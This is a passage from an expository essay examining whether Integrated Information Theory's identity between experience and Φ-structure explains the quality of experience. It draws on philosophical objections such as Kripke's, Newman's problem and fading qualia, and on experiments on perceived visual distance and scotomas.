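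A structuralist can reply that the real structure of colour experience is richer than this and gives each axis a unique role. Chalmers doubts that more structure would help. He cites the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She could learn every mathematical fact about what people experience when they see roses and still not know what seeing them is like. If so, even a complete Φ-structure would not tell her. Structuralists may deny that there is any further fact she doesn't know, so the argument mainly persuades people who already think that structure leaves something out.

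Chalmers nevertheless thinks that a science of consciousness should concentrate on structure, because scientists can communicate and test claims about it. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) also defends structuralism as a method, which researchers can use even if they doubt it as a philosophical view. Successful research on the structure of experience is therefore not evidence that quality is nothing but structure.

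IIT and Russellian monism might seem to complement each other, since IIT describes causal structure and Russellian monism is a view about what has that structure. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch asked whether IIT is compatible with the version of Russellian monism on which the basic constituents of matter have experiences. Defenders of that version must explain how tiny experiences could combine into one human experience. IIT could help, because its rule for finding complexes specifies which collections of things form a single subject.

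Mørch concluded that the two theories are incompatible as they stand. IIT locates an experience at the grain where integrated information is greatest, which might be the grain of neurons. The experience would then match only the brain's coarse structure and could not supply an inner nature for the finer physical structure. She suggested that modifying IIT slightly might remove the conflict.

Matteo Grasso defends IIT against Russellian monism in *IIT vs. Russellian Monism*, also from 2019. He argues that if qualities are distinct from the causal powers they underlie, a quality could change while all causal powers stayed the same. A person's red could turn into another colour with no effect on anything. Grasso calls such qualities "fickle" and argues that IIT rules them out if one interprets it as saying that causal powers are themselves qualities. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*,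 which he co-wrote, also rejects Russell's split between quality and structure. It holds that the structure of an experience is intrinsic, so it needs nothing further to underlie it.

Excluding fickle qualities is an advantage of IIT if they are absurd, because a theory that permits them permits differences that no one could ever detect. But IIT excludes them, like the inverted spectrum, only by assuming the identity. A Russellian monist could also exclude them from the actual world by adding a law that ties each quality to a certain causal role.

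### Qualia made of associations

One can reject hidden qualities without accepting IIT. Loorits (2019) argues in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains* that qualities such as the redness of red are entirely structural and only seem simple. He builds on a proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, suggesting that each quality consists of a huge network of unconscious associations, which exists in the brain as a complex pattern of neural activity.

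Loorits agrees with IIT's proponents that experience is internal to the subject and that redness has hidden parts. But he thinks the parts are associations present in neural processes, whereas IIT's distinctions and relations are causal powers that an almost silent brain could also have. He also thinks that, with sufficiently good technology, researchers could stimulate a person's brain in a way that reveals to that person the associations within a quality. Tononi and Boly, by contrast, suspect that the brain lacks the connections needed to attend to parts of a hue.

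Testing Loorits's prediction would provide useful evidence, but the result might be hard to interpret. If stimulation made a person think of blood, fire and ripe fruit when they saw red, these associations might make up redness or only accompany it.

### Quality that follows function

Chalmers thinks that structure leaves out quality, but that quality still depends on functional organization in a lawlike way. His principle of organizational invariance states that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. To count as fine-grained, it must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation.

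He defended the principle in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) with a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Applied to someone called Ann, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of Ann's brain with the same functional organization experiences blue where she experiences red.
2. Replace Ann's neurons with silicon chips a few at a time, so that each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neurons did. This gives a series of systems that leads from Ann to the copy, all with the same organization.
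3. Since the series starts with red and ends with blue, it must contain two systems that differ in only a small part of the brain, say a tenth, but have noticeably different colour experiences.
4. Take the one with more neurons, install the other's silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace, and add a switch between them.
5. Each time someone flips the switch, the colour she experiences changes. But her functional organization stays the same, so she does not react and sincerely says that nothing has happened.
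6. It is very implausible that an attentive, rational person could have such large changes in her experience without ever noticing. The supposition in the first step is therefore probably false.

Chalmers thinks that unnoticed changes would not occur in a world with our natural laws, but he does not claim that they are logically impossible. He argues in a similar way that experience would not fade as the chips replaced the neurons.

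A defender of IIT can accept that Ann would not notice. In this argument, noticing something means forming a judgment and being ready to act on it, and IIT separates such abilities from experience with its slogan "being is not doing". If the silicon circuit had a different cause-effect structure, the switch could change her experience without changing her judgments. This reply is consistent, but it allows people to be completely wrong about obvious features of their own present experience. That is a problem for IIT because it relies on introspection for its axioms and its account of space.

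*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* also argues that researchers can only study neural structures that systematically influence behaviour, because they learn about the structure of experience through reports and other behaviour. Inactivating a silent cell may leave all current processing unchanged, so the change in experience that IIT implies might never show up in a report. This is close to the "unfolding argument", which applies the point to whole networks. This reasoning shows that such a change would be hard to test for, but does not rule it out.

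The paper also argues that what a structure represents depends on its function. One two-dimensional pattern of neural activity might represent colours on a red-green and a blue-yellow axis, while another with the same form might represent emotions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. The first represents colour because of where its inputs come from and how the rest of the brain uses it. IIT's proponents would instead look for a difference between the causal structures that the two groups of cells specify.

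### How much of a quality space is in one experience?

Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, ask how computational theories can explain similarity relations in experience. People may experience relations only among qualities that are present, such as a red and an orange patch in view together. A thermometer reading of 20 degrees likewise has a place on a scale but does not display the rest of the scale. Alternatively, the whole quality space may contribute to each experience, even of a single colour, just as the blue dot on a phone's map shows where someone is only because of the map around it.

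An experiment could in principle distinguish these views. Researchers would change the network that responds to colours, for instance by disabling some of its cells, and then artificially recreate the exact pattern of activity that used to accompany red. Red should now feel different if the whole space matters, but the same if only present relations matter.

Fleming and Shea show that the answer would also affect theories of when a state becomes conscious. Theorists who hold that activity in sensory areas is enough can easily accept that the whole space matters, because the sensory network embodies it. So can those who think that another process selects or shares sensory activity without copying it. That would be harder to accept for those who think that a sensory content becomes conscious only when another part of the brain represents it again in full, since that part would have to reproduce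 the whole space. In the prefrontal cortex, which is often proposed for this role, the coding of sensory features stretches and shrinks with the task. Nobody has established whether the qualities people experience change with it.

IIT's proponents predict that an experience can change while the pattern of activity stays the same. Rafael Malach, who thinks that sensory areas are enough for consciousness, suggests that the lateral connections within them embody a quality space, and he could make the same prediction without mentioning causal distinctions or Φ. Confirming the prediction would count against theories on which only present activity matters. To favour IIT over Malach's view, an experiment would have to show a specific change that follows from the cause-effect structure and not from the similarities among activity patterns.

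### Same behaviour, different causal structure

The views differ most clearly about two systems that behave in exactly the same way but have different causal structures.

| View | Could the quality of their experiences differ? |
|---|---|
| IIT (the strong version) | Yes, if their Φ-structures differ. A system that contains no complex has no experience at all. |
| Neurophenomenal structuralism | Not if both are conscious and their experiences have the same places in the same quality space. |
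| Qualia Structure programme | Yes. The same similarity judgments are evidence of the same experiences, but not proof. |
| Weak IIT | No general answer for systems unlike those that researchers have studied. |
| Russellian monism | Yes, and perhaps even if their causal structures were the same. |
| Loorits | Yes, if their internal networks of associations differ. |
| Organizational invariance | Not if they have the same fine-grained functional organization. The same behaviour is not enough to guarantee this. |

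## Whether an identity closes the gap between same form and same quality

Someone can accept that an experience and a physical system share a structure and still ask why that structure feels the way it does. IIT's proponents think anyone who asks this is mistaking one thing for two. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* warns in a note against reading the explanatory identity as "an isomorphism between two different 'things'", and Albantakis and colleagues make the same point in IIT 4.0.

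An identity can remove the need for an explanation. People once had separate names for a bright object in the evening sky and one in the morning sky, and someone who thought these were two objects might have wondered why they had the same orbit. Since both are Venus, the matching orbits need no explanation. Likewise, if an experience is its Φ-structure, it makes no sense to ask why the two have the same form. But IIT's proponents need reasons to think that an experience and its Φ-structure are identical, just as astronomers needed evidence that there was only one planet.

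Haun and Tononi also hope to use the identity to avoid a fault they find in Gestalt psychology, which matched the extendedness of experience to electric fields that were already extended. A Φ-structure does not have this problem, because causes and effects can overlap without being spread out in space. The eight units of the simulated line could be in eight different cities, as long as their connections worked. But this raises the opposite worry, since an explanation is circular if the physical side already has the quality, and if the physical side lacks it, the source of the quality still has to be explained. IIT's proponents answer that the Φ-structure does not produce a feeling of extendedness, because feeling extended is the same thing as having those relations.

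### From a match to an identity

If an experience is identical to some structure, the two must match. Haun and Tononi rely on this when they deny that an experience is identical to a pattern of brain activity, since no such pattern contains a counterpart for every spot and distance in the experience. But a match does not establish an identity, because experiences and Φ-structures would match just as well if they were distinct and a law of nature tied each experience to its own structure.

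Philosophers who identified mental states with brain states in the 1950s and 60s faced the complaint that their identities were "brute", because they declared two things to be one without making clear how they could be. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* argues that IIT avoids this problem by building the physical side of its identity from experience, translating its axioms into causal terms. The result is a kind of causal structure that could plausibly be an experience.

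This makes the identity easier to understand but limits what counts as evidence for it. If theorists design the physical side to mirror the axioms, we should expect the two to agree. Features that nobody built in would be better evidence. Extendedness is such a feature, because no axiom mentions it, so the case for the identity depends heavily on the account of space.

Even the translation from axioms to postulates is open to doubt. In *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?*, Negro grants for the sake of argument that the axioms are true and complete, and asks whether they support IIT's postulates over others. He calls this a data-fitting issue and compares it to finding a footprint outside a window. The footprint is evidence of a burglar, and a burglar would explain the footprint. This circularity is not a problem, but a roofer would explain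 the footprint too. Choosing between the two explanations requires background knowledge, such as whether anyone had arranged repairs.

The unity of experience likewise supports IIT's integration postulate, because the postulate would explain it. But that unity might equally support a rival postulate, on which information contributes to consciousness only if a system broadcasts it to a central module that binds it together. Negro argues that IIT's proponents have not made explicit the background knowledge that would show their postulates to be the best ones. He does not argue that the postulates are wrong.

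He suggests they could appeal to pandispositionalism, the view that all fundamental properties are causal powers. This would exclude the broadcasting postulate because the postulate does not mention causes and effects. However, a rival could probably restate it in causal terms, for example by requiring every mechanism to affect a common set of units. Pandispositionalism is also controversial, and a Russellian monist, who thinks qualities underlie causal powers, would reject it.

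The account of space also leaves some room for fitting the structure to the experience. Haun and Tononi give a looser and a stricter definition of a spot's region. The looser one counts every distinction that the spot includes, while the stricter one counts only those that fuse, step by step, into the spot, so that the region of CDE contains CD and DE but not the single units. They also give a looser and a stricter definition of size. Introspection is too coarse to show which definition is right, so either could pass as a match for the experience.

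Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) write in *We need to explain subjective experience* that the description of experience itself needs firmer support. They recommend interviewing many people about what it is like to experience space, using methods designed for the purpose, and isolating what their descriptions share before comparing the result with the brain. They argue that if a few theorists have described spatial experience wrongly, no amount of brain data will correct the error.

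IIT's proponents can reply that they have less freedom than this suggests. They used the same relations for a line and a plane, and scrambled networks did not show those relations. They also regard introspection as a starting point that later experiments can correct. These points are a reasonable defence of the match, but they do not show that it is an identity.

### The charge of mistaken identity

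In *The integrated information theory of consciousness: A case of mistaken identity*, Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021) argue that IIT's proponents have measured something real and mistaken it for consciousness. In their analysis, Φ measures how effectively a network with varied parts spreads information throughout itself. Power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks also do this, so IIT implies that they are conscious. Merker and his co-authors object that IIT's proponents embrace this result when they should treat it as evidence against the theory.

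Their article drew 23 commentaries, four of them by IIT researchers. In one commentary, Tononi and colleagues answered that a cause-effect structure has nothing to do with transferring information. The simulated line partly supports this reply, since its eight silent units send no signals but still specify a rich structure. IIT's rule for choosing complexes also excludes some of the examples. A social network cannot be a complex if its members' brains contain complexes with a higher φₛ, because overlapping sets cannot both be complexes. The rule gives no such reason for excluding a power grid. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf responded to the commentaries in a 2022 article with the same main title as the original.

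Their criticism concerns Φ, a single number that measures how much consciousness a system has, whereas IIT identifies the quality of an experience with how a structure is organized. IIT could be wrong about the amount of consciousness and still be right about why space feels extended. But the number and the structure come from the same postulates, so anyone who is sure that power grids have no experiences has a reason to doubt that a Φ-structure is an experience.

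Merker and his co-authors also favour a different mathematical structure. Negro reports that they think the Projective Consciousness Model's notion of a point of view best accounts for the fact that experience exists for a subject. The model uses projective geometry, the geometry of perspective, which suits the feeling of looking out from somewhere. Haun and Tononi did not model that feeling. If projective geometry matched one aspect of spatial experience and a grid's Φ-structure matched another, the matches alone would not show which structure, if either, was the experience.

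### Could the same structure feel different?

Saul Kripke raised a problem for identities between experiences and physical things in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. It begins with a point about names. A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. "Venus" is one, but "the brightest planet" is not, because another planet could have been brighter. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so if $a$ and $b$ are rigid designators,

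$$a=b \;\Rightarrow\; \Box(a=b),$$

where $\Box$ means "necessarily". People may have to discover such an identity by observation, but if it is true, it could not have been false.

If the experience of a blank wall is identical to a certain Φ-structure, that structure could not exist without the experience or feel any other way. Yet both seem possible, since one can apparently imagine a brain with exactly the same causal powers that has no experience, or that hears a sound instead of seeing a blank wall.

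It can also seem that heat could exist without the motion of molecules, but Kripke had an explanation for that impression. Someone who thinks they are imagining heat without moving molecules is really imagining that something else causes the sensation of heat. Something else could cause that sensation, but it would not be heat. The explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. IIT's proponents seem unable to use it for any experience because, as Negro notes, their approach allows no gap between how consciousness appears to its subject and how it is.

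They could say instead that people imagine the structure badly. Even the simulated line has far more relations than anyone can hold in mind. Someone who had never checked might find it conceivable that 2,147,483,647 is not prime, although it necessarily is. Similarly, a person who fully grasped the structure of spatial experience might see that it had to feel spatial. Chalmers and others who find the story of Mary in her black-and-white room convincing would deny this.

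Another reply draws on a reading of the identity that Signorelli and colleagues favour. On this reading, a person who has an experience and a researcher who works out its cause-effect structure are learning about the same thing, one from the inside and the other from the outside. People can then imagine the experience and the structure existing separately because they have two ways of thinking about one thing. This explains why the two seem separable but does not show that they are inseparable. Someone who already accepts the identity can rely on this reply, but it would not persuade anyone else.

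Colour makes Kripke's argument harder to assess. According to Closer to Truth's *Loorits's Structural Realism*, Kristjan Loorits argued that the redness of red is a structure of associations but later concluded that a hard problem remains, because people seem to experience such qualities without being aware of their relational parts. If redness has parts that nobody notices, it is not entirely as it appears. IIT's proponents could then say that people who imagine redness without its structure are imagining something that only seems like redness. But this would weaken their claim that experience is exactly as it appears to its subject, which they use to defend the axioms.

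They could also treat the identity as a useful explanation that need not hold in every possible situation. Kripke's argument would then no longer apply. But they could not then use the identity to show that an inverted spectrum is impossible, since the same structure might have felt different.

### Any set of the right size can have the structure

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticized Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world, on the grounds that it is too easy for things to have a given structure. Suppose trains run from Ash to Birch and from Birch to Cedar. In mathematics, a relation is just a list of ordered pairs, so we can give a teapot, a cloud and the number seven the same structure by listing (teapot, cloud) and (cloud, seven).

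More generally, let $C$ be a set with a relation $R$, and let $D$ be any set with the same number of members. One pairs the members of $C$ with those of $D$ by a one-to-one mapping $f$, and then defines

$$R_D=\{(f(x),f(y)) : (x,y)\in R\}.$$

The set $D$ now has the same structure as $C$. So if a theory claims only that some relation gives an experience a certain structure, we learn from it only how many parts the experience has.

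In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner (2024) warns that this could make IIT's claim about quality empty, because the theory has no general way to translate a Φ-structure into a feeling. With people, researchers can point to what they mean, such as the way one spot lies inside another. They have no shared language for doing this with a bat, though the theory is supposed to apply to bats too.

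IIT's proponents can answer that they restrict which relations count. Two distinctions stand in a causal relation only if their causes or effects overlap irreducibly, and listing the teapot with the cloud does not make their causes overlap. Kleiner reports that Chalmers, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, thinks any attempt to construct the world from structure needs something beyond logic to exclude such arbitrary relations. IIT uses causation to exclude them.

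*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* argues instead that Newman's problem affects theories that define a quality by its relations to other qualities, and that IIT avoids it because each quality has its own internal structure. By itself, this leaves the same problem within the quality. If the internal structure of redness is described only as a set of parts in some relation, any set with the right number of parts fits the description. Newman's argument fails because the relation is causal, whether it holds within a quality or between qualities.

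Causation determines which relations count on the physical side, but the phenomenal relations need specifying too. People can identify spatial relations through introspection, for example by noticing that one region lies inside another. For red, nobody knows what the relations would feel like. The claim that redness has the same structure as some kernel, the sub-structure that would correspond to a hue, is therefore not very informative until researchers can derive something testable from it. A proponent could reply that the causal relations are the phenomenal ones, so specifying one side specifies both. This is correct if the identity is true, but a sceptic has no reason to accept the identity.

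Kleiner proposes a repair that does not depend on IIT. Following his work with Ludwig, he requires that the feature of experience corresponding to the relation persist through changes of experience that preserve the relation and disappear in those that do not. He rejects two weaker conditions. Requiring only that some feature correspond to the relation does not specify which feature. Requiring the feature to connect the same number of things as the relation is still too weak, because very different relations can connect two things.

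He acknowledges a worry about how much of a structure this condition can identify. In a simple order, for example, any change that preserves "earlier than" also preserves "later than", so the condition cannot distinguish the two relations. The same limit affects IIT's account of time, because someone has to specify which end of the directed structure feels like now.

### The two ends of an empty line

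The simulated line of eight units raises a further difficulty when all its units are off. Number the units from 1 to 8, so that A is 1 and H is 8, and let $\rho$ be the reflection that sends each unit $i$ to $9-i$. It swaps A with H, B with G, C with F and D with E. The connections are the same in both directions, and every unit follows the same rule, so for any states $s$ and $\bar{s}$,

$$p(\rho(\bar{s})\mid\rho(s))=p(\bar{s}\mid s).$$

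Reflecting the grid leaves the all-off state unchanged, so every step of the calculation gives a mechanism and its mirror image the same values. If DE, for example, had two equally good purviews that mirrored each other, choosing one would break the symmetry, but nothing in the grid would determine which to choose.

ABC and FGH are mirror images. Each includes five smaller unbroken runs of units and lies within five larger ones. Each has only one boundary, at CD for ABC and at EF for FGH. Their relations to the rest of the line are exactly the same, but mirrored. Border effects distinguish the ends of the line from the middle, but not one end from the other. The labels A and H do not distinguish the ends either, since Haun and Tononi insist that these labels do not exist for the system itself.

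If quality is structure, nothing makes ABC feel different from FGH. They are still two spots, since they share no units and both lie within the whole, so the experience would contain two opposite ends with the same quality. Kant described a related puzzle in 1768. The distances and angles between the parts of a left hand are the same as those between the parts of a right hand, yet the hands differ.

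Switching some units on does not always break the symmetry. Haun and Tononi imitated a bright patch by switching on C, D, E and F, which are in the exact middle of the line, so the reflection still preserves everything. A patch at B, C and D would break the symmetry because it would be nearer to one end, but its mirror image at E, F and G would specify a structure of exactly the same form. If the line were a whole complex, IIT would therefore imply that a light near one end feels the same as a light near the other. A device outside the complex could be wired to press a different button in each case, so the system's reports would differ even though its experiences were the same.

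To most people, a star on the left and a star on the right seem to feel different. IIT's proponents can attribute this to factors the simulation leaves out. Haun and Tononi expect grids for the body and for movement to be closely related to visual space, and a person's hands, habits and brain hemispheres are not perfectly symmetrical. Connection strength also varies across real cortical grids. Any of these could give the left a different structure from the right. On this account, left and right differ only through their relations to other contents, and would not differ in a purely spatial experience. Introspection cannot easily check this, since people can never experience space on its own.

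The same applies to up and down. A hexagonal patch of the flat grid, with all units off, would have twelve symmetries, counting the one that leaves everything in place, so its top and bottom would be as alike as its left and right. The directed grid for time is different because its connections are stronger in one direction, and reflecting the grid would reverse that direction. IIT can therefore account for a difference between then and now within the grid itself.

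*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* notes that IIT 4.0 has no principled measure of how similar two Φ-structures are, and suggests using the method that aligned people's colour structures without labels. Applied to two copies of the empty line, this method would find two perfect alignments, one the right way round and one reversed. Someone who believes in hidden qualities would say that one of these alignments might pair spots that really feel the same. If the identity is true, there is no further fact about which spots feel the same, so neither alignment is better.

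### Is the structure the experience or a description of it?

IIT's answer to Newman's objection requires causal powers that really exist, not just ones that appear in a researcher's calculations. But Albantakis and colleagues call physical existence "an explanatory construct", which conscious observers assess by observing and manipulating things. They hold that only the existence of experience is immediate and beyond doubt.

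Signorelli and colleagues collect similar statements by IIT's proponents and conclude that the theory puts experience first, both in what exists and in what people know. On their reading, a physical thing exists only if it is conscious, is part of something conscious, or is observed or manipulated by a conscious being. Ignacio Cea, Niccolò Negro and Camilo Signorelli called this position "eliminative idealism" in 2023. Idealism is the view that reality is fundamentally mental, and this version is eliminative because it holds that anything without one of these connections to consciousness does not exist.

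This seems to conflict with IIT's commitment to realism, the assumption that something exists and persists independently of our own experience. IIT's proponents could resolve this conflict with their proposal, quoted by Signorelli and colleagues, that every atom either exists for itself or belongs to a larger unit that is part of something that does. A rock that nobody sees could then exist because its atoms have tiny experiences of their own. The physical world would be independent of human experience, but not of experience altogether. However, nobody could check most of the world's experiences.

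A harder problem for the identity is that, according to Signorelli and colleagues, IIT makes the physical depend on experience for its existence but explains experience by the physical. If the structure is the experience, neither can be more real than the other, because nothing is more real than itself. If the structure is an observer's description of the experience, experience can come first. But then the two are as distinct as a subway and its map, and even a perfect description doesn't explain why the experience feels as it does.

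Signorelli and colleagues think earlier versions of IIT strongly implied that experience and structure are one thing, and that the current version treats the identity mainly as a tool for explanation. They argue that if consciousness has an inner and an outer view, the identity must also be about what exists. They also say IIT's proponents may have confused two issues, because the fact that people know their own experience directly and infer the physical world from its effects does not mean that experience can exist without causal power.

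IIT's proponents could therefore say that experience is causal power, and that introspection and experiment are two ways of finding out about it. Matteo Grasso's pandispositionalist reading of IIT is close to this view. The view fits the claim that the structure is the experience, and it supplies the real causal powers that the answer to Newman's objection needs. But the proponents would have to stop describing the physical side as a mere construct. They would also have to apply to experience their principle that to exist is to have causal power, which they currently apply only to physical things.

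Signorelli and colleagues see a further gap because causal power is not among IIT's axioms. IIT's proponents leave it out because people can conceive of an experience without causation, such as one of a pure red canvas. The identity could still hold, since an experience could be a causal structure without including any experience of causation, just as water is H₂O without looking like molecules. But people could not then tell by introspection that experience is causal, and the step from axioms to postulates would remain a hypothesis about the nature of experience.

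The choice also bears on whether experience can influence behaviour. Signorelli and colleagues discuss an example by IIT's proponents in which two networks, a grid and a map, keep an eye fixed on a target, but only the grid has spatial experience. Each network's physical workings fully explain its behaviour, so experience seems to add nothing. If experience is the grid's causal structure, it at least consists of causal powers, although the map performs the same task without that structure. If the structure only describes the experience, it is unclear how the experience could affect the eye.

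### What the identity would settle

The identity answers some questions about quality because it implies that there is no further fact to discover. Other questions depend on whether the identity is true and which structure it concerns.

| Question | Answer if the identity is strictly true | What evidence would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Why do an experience and its Φ-structure match? | They are one thing. | That every distinction and relation has a counterpart in the experience |
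| Could the same Φ-structure feel different, or like nothing? | No. | That experience changes as predicted when the structure changes |
| Could one person's red be another's green although their Φ-structures have the same form? | No. | That red has an internal structure, and what it is |
| Do the two ends of a symmetrical space differ in quality? | No. | What breaks the symmetry in people who feel a difference |
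| Which structure is the experience? | The identity alone does not say. | Which postulates and which version of the calculation are right |

Even if every prediction in the right-hand column came true, someone could still hold that quality is distinct from structure and that a strict law ties each quality to its Φ-structure. This view would make the same predictions about actual people, so no experiment could refute it without refuting the identity too. The identity would be simpler, since it needs one thing where the other view needs two things and a law. Scientists reason this way when they say that heat is molecular motion rather than something that always accompanies it. But we can use simplicity to choose only between views that fit the facts equally well, and the match between experience and Φ-structures is still rough for space and untested for colour.

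## Experiments on connectivity and experienced space

IIT's most distinctive prediction about space is that changing the connections among neurons in a cortical grid should change how space feels, even if activity and behaviour stay comparable, as Grasso and colleagues require. If experience consisted of activity alone, changing the connections would affect experience only if it altered the activity.

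Experimenters cannot test the strictest form of this prediction by asking people what they see, because if every neuron fired exactly as before, the reports would be the same too. They therefore need a looser version, in which the grid's activity is much the same during the experience but activity differs later, on the way to the report. A critic can then attribute a change in the reports to that later activity.

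A positive result would not establish the identity, since a strict law linking cause-effect structure and experience as two separate things would predict the same change. Experiments can at best show whether the quality of experienced space depends on causal structure, on neural activity or on a high-level model of the surroundings.

### Flashing two points together

Neurons that repeatedly fire together tend to form stronger connections. In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) tried to use this to strengthen lateral connections in people's visual cortex, with a flashing routine adapted from experiments on cats. They reasoned that a stronger connection between the cells for two places would make the places feel more closely related, and therefore nearer together.

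Thirty young adults kept their eyes on a central mark while two dots flashed together to the right of it, one above the other. A two-minute training session contained 275 flashes, each lasting about 8 milliseconds. Before and after training, the participants briefly saw a pair of dots on each side and said which pair looked further apart, or whether the two looked equal. The experimenters varied the distance between the dots on the untrained left side to find where it looked equal to the distance on the right. Each participant completed seven runs with different distances between the flashing dots, from 3.2 to 5.6 degrees of visual angle (the full moon is about half a degree wide).

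One dot was in the upper half of the visual field and the other in the lower half. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, maps both halves onto one continuous sheet, whereas the neighbouring areas V2 and V3 each map them onto two separate pieces. A short-range effect that spans the two halves therefore suggests that V1 is involved.

After training, the dots on the trained side looked closer together.

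| Dots compared | Distance between the flashing dots | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| At the trained places | 4.4 degrees, the best distance for the group | 3.5% |
| At the trained places | 1.2 degrees more or less than that | 1.1% |
| At the trained places | Each person's own best distance | 7.2% |
| At the trained places | 0.4 degrees more or less than that | 2.6% |
| At the trained places | 0.8 degrees more or less than that | 0.8% |
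| 0.4 degrees further apart than the trained places | Each person's own best distance | 4.2% |
| 0.8 degrees further apart than the trained places | Each person's own best distance | 3.6% |

Song and colleagues had predicted that an intermediate distance would work best. If the dots are too close, they excite overlapping groups of cells, and if they are too far apart, few direct connections join the groups. A distance of 4.4 degrees corresponds to about 12 millimetres in V1, within the reach of its lateral connections. They had also predicted the contraction between the outer, untrained places, because the changed connections link those places indirectly.

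The 7.2% figure is probably too high. To allow for differences between people's brains, Song and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's results and aligned the results at each curve's peak. With noisy data, this tends to exaggerate the peak, and could produce one even if the true effect were the same at every distance. As a rough check, if only the stretch between the flashing dots had shrunk, by 7.2% of 4.4 degrees, the outer pairs should have looked about 6.6% and 6.1% closer together, but they looked only 4.2% and 3.6% closer. The group figures without this alignment are more reliable and still show a contraction that depends on distance, although the evidence for the dependence (*p* = 0.010) is much weaker than the evidence for the contraction.

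### Other explanations for the contraction

Song and colleagues inferred the strengthening of connections from the routine's effect in cats. They did not measure it, because brain scans are too coarse to show changes on the scale of 10 millimetres. They acknowledge that training may instead have changed the participants' attention or the signals that reach the cortex from the eyes.

Response bias could explain part of the result. Participants knew which side had flashed, and after two minutes of flashing they may have become more inclined to call the pair on that side narrower. Every distance would then seem to contract, including those between the outer places, so the spread to untrained places is not evidence against response bias. But response bias would not explain why training at 4.4 degrees had about three times the effect of training at distances 1.2 degrees away, since the routine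 was otherwise the same.

Adaptation is a more serious alternative explanation. Song and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pairs of dots look closer together after people have stared at a large field of random dots. They take it as a sign that the visual cortex has an "internal metric", which they think lateral connections provide. But the finding also shows that distances can contract without any training that pairs two particular places. Adaptation would again have to explain the best distance. Flashing the two dots slightly out of step would have been a useful control, because it should adapt the same cells but strengthen their connections less. Song and colleagues tried various delays on three people in pilot work, but the main experiment had no such condition.

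Even if the training did strengthen lateral connections, the test dots would then also evoke different activity, because each group of cells would influence the other more. The experiment therefore does not hold activity constant, and a theorist who identifies experience with activity can accept the result, as can someone who thinks, like Rafael Malach, that lateral connections embody a quality space. Song and colleagues also derived their prediction from a simple link between connection strength and felt closeness, not from an unfolded cause-effect structure. The result supports the idea that lateral connections help determine perceived distance, but it is little reason to favour IIT over other theories in which they have this role.

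*Visual space perception*, from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes a follow-up project with Haun and Tononi on the neural mechanisms behind the contraction. The largest gap in the argument would be closed by evidence that connection strength changed and that the size of the change predicted how much each person's space contracted.

### When part of the visual cortex is missing

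Damage to the visual cortex changes the grid far more than two minutes of flashing does. It can leave a blind region, called a scotoma, in the same part of the visual field of both eyes. Blindness in half the field is called hemianopia.

In the first hours and days, patients are generally unaware of the loss, even when it covers half of what they used to see. They usually realise it later because they run into trouble in daily life. The early unawareness fits IIT, which holds that a destroyed grid leaves no blank area to notice. But some stroke patients are also unaware that an arm is paralysed, so a failure to monitor one's own abilities might explain both kinds of unawareness.

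Blindsight shows that spatial information can guide behaviour when a person reports no spatial experience. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient who could point to lights in his blind field while denying that he saw them. According to IIT, surviving pathways could carry information about location without specifying an extended structure. But the same dissociation would also be expected if consciousness requires the brain to make information widely available, since the information guides the patient's hand without reaching the systems for reasoning and report. Some researchers also suspect that such patients have faint conscious vision but hesitate to call it seeing.

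Other patients with V1 damage do report seeing fast movement in the blind field. IIT can accommodate this because higher visual areas also have lateral connections, and Song and colleagues suggest that these specify a coarser visual space. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because it allows for some spatial experience after the loss of V1 but does not yet predict how much.

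### Judging distance across a gap

If a scotoma removes part of experienced space, the places on either side of it might feel closer together. Researchers are testing this in INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on the experiments and what each theory predicts. INTREPID compares IIT with two theories based on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its internal model when the predictions fail.

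Karl Friston's active inference holds that conscious perception requires sampling the world, for example by moving the eyes or shifting attention. Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism holds that experience depends on high-level representations that combine several senses and stay tied to low-level detail. In both theories, the brain infers the layout of visual space, so damage to early visual cortex need not shrink that space.

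| Experiment | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge distances across a scotoma | Contraction | No change or a small contraction | No systematic change |
| People judge distances across the natural blind spot | Contraction | No change or a small contraction | No bias, but less precise judgements |
| Light inactivates silent cells in mouse V1 | Space on one side is lost | No change | No change |
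| Light inactivates V1 cells with normal background activity | Space on one side is lost | Space on one side is lost | Altered performance, in no definite direction |

Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* that a prediction may follow from the core of a theory or from auxiliary assumptions that its supporters could give up. A failed prediction damages a theory more if it follows from the core. The collaborators also plan to combine the data from all the experiments into one measure of how much support each theory has gained. By early December 2026 they had published no results from the scotoma, blind-spot or mouse experiments.

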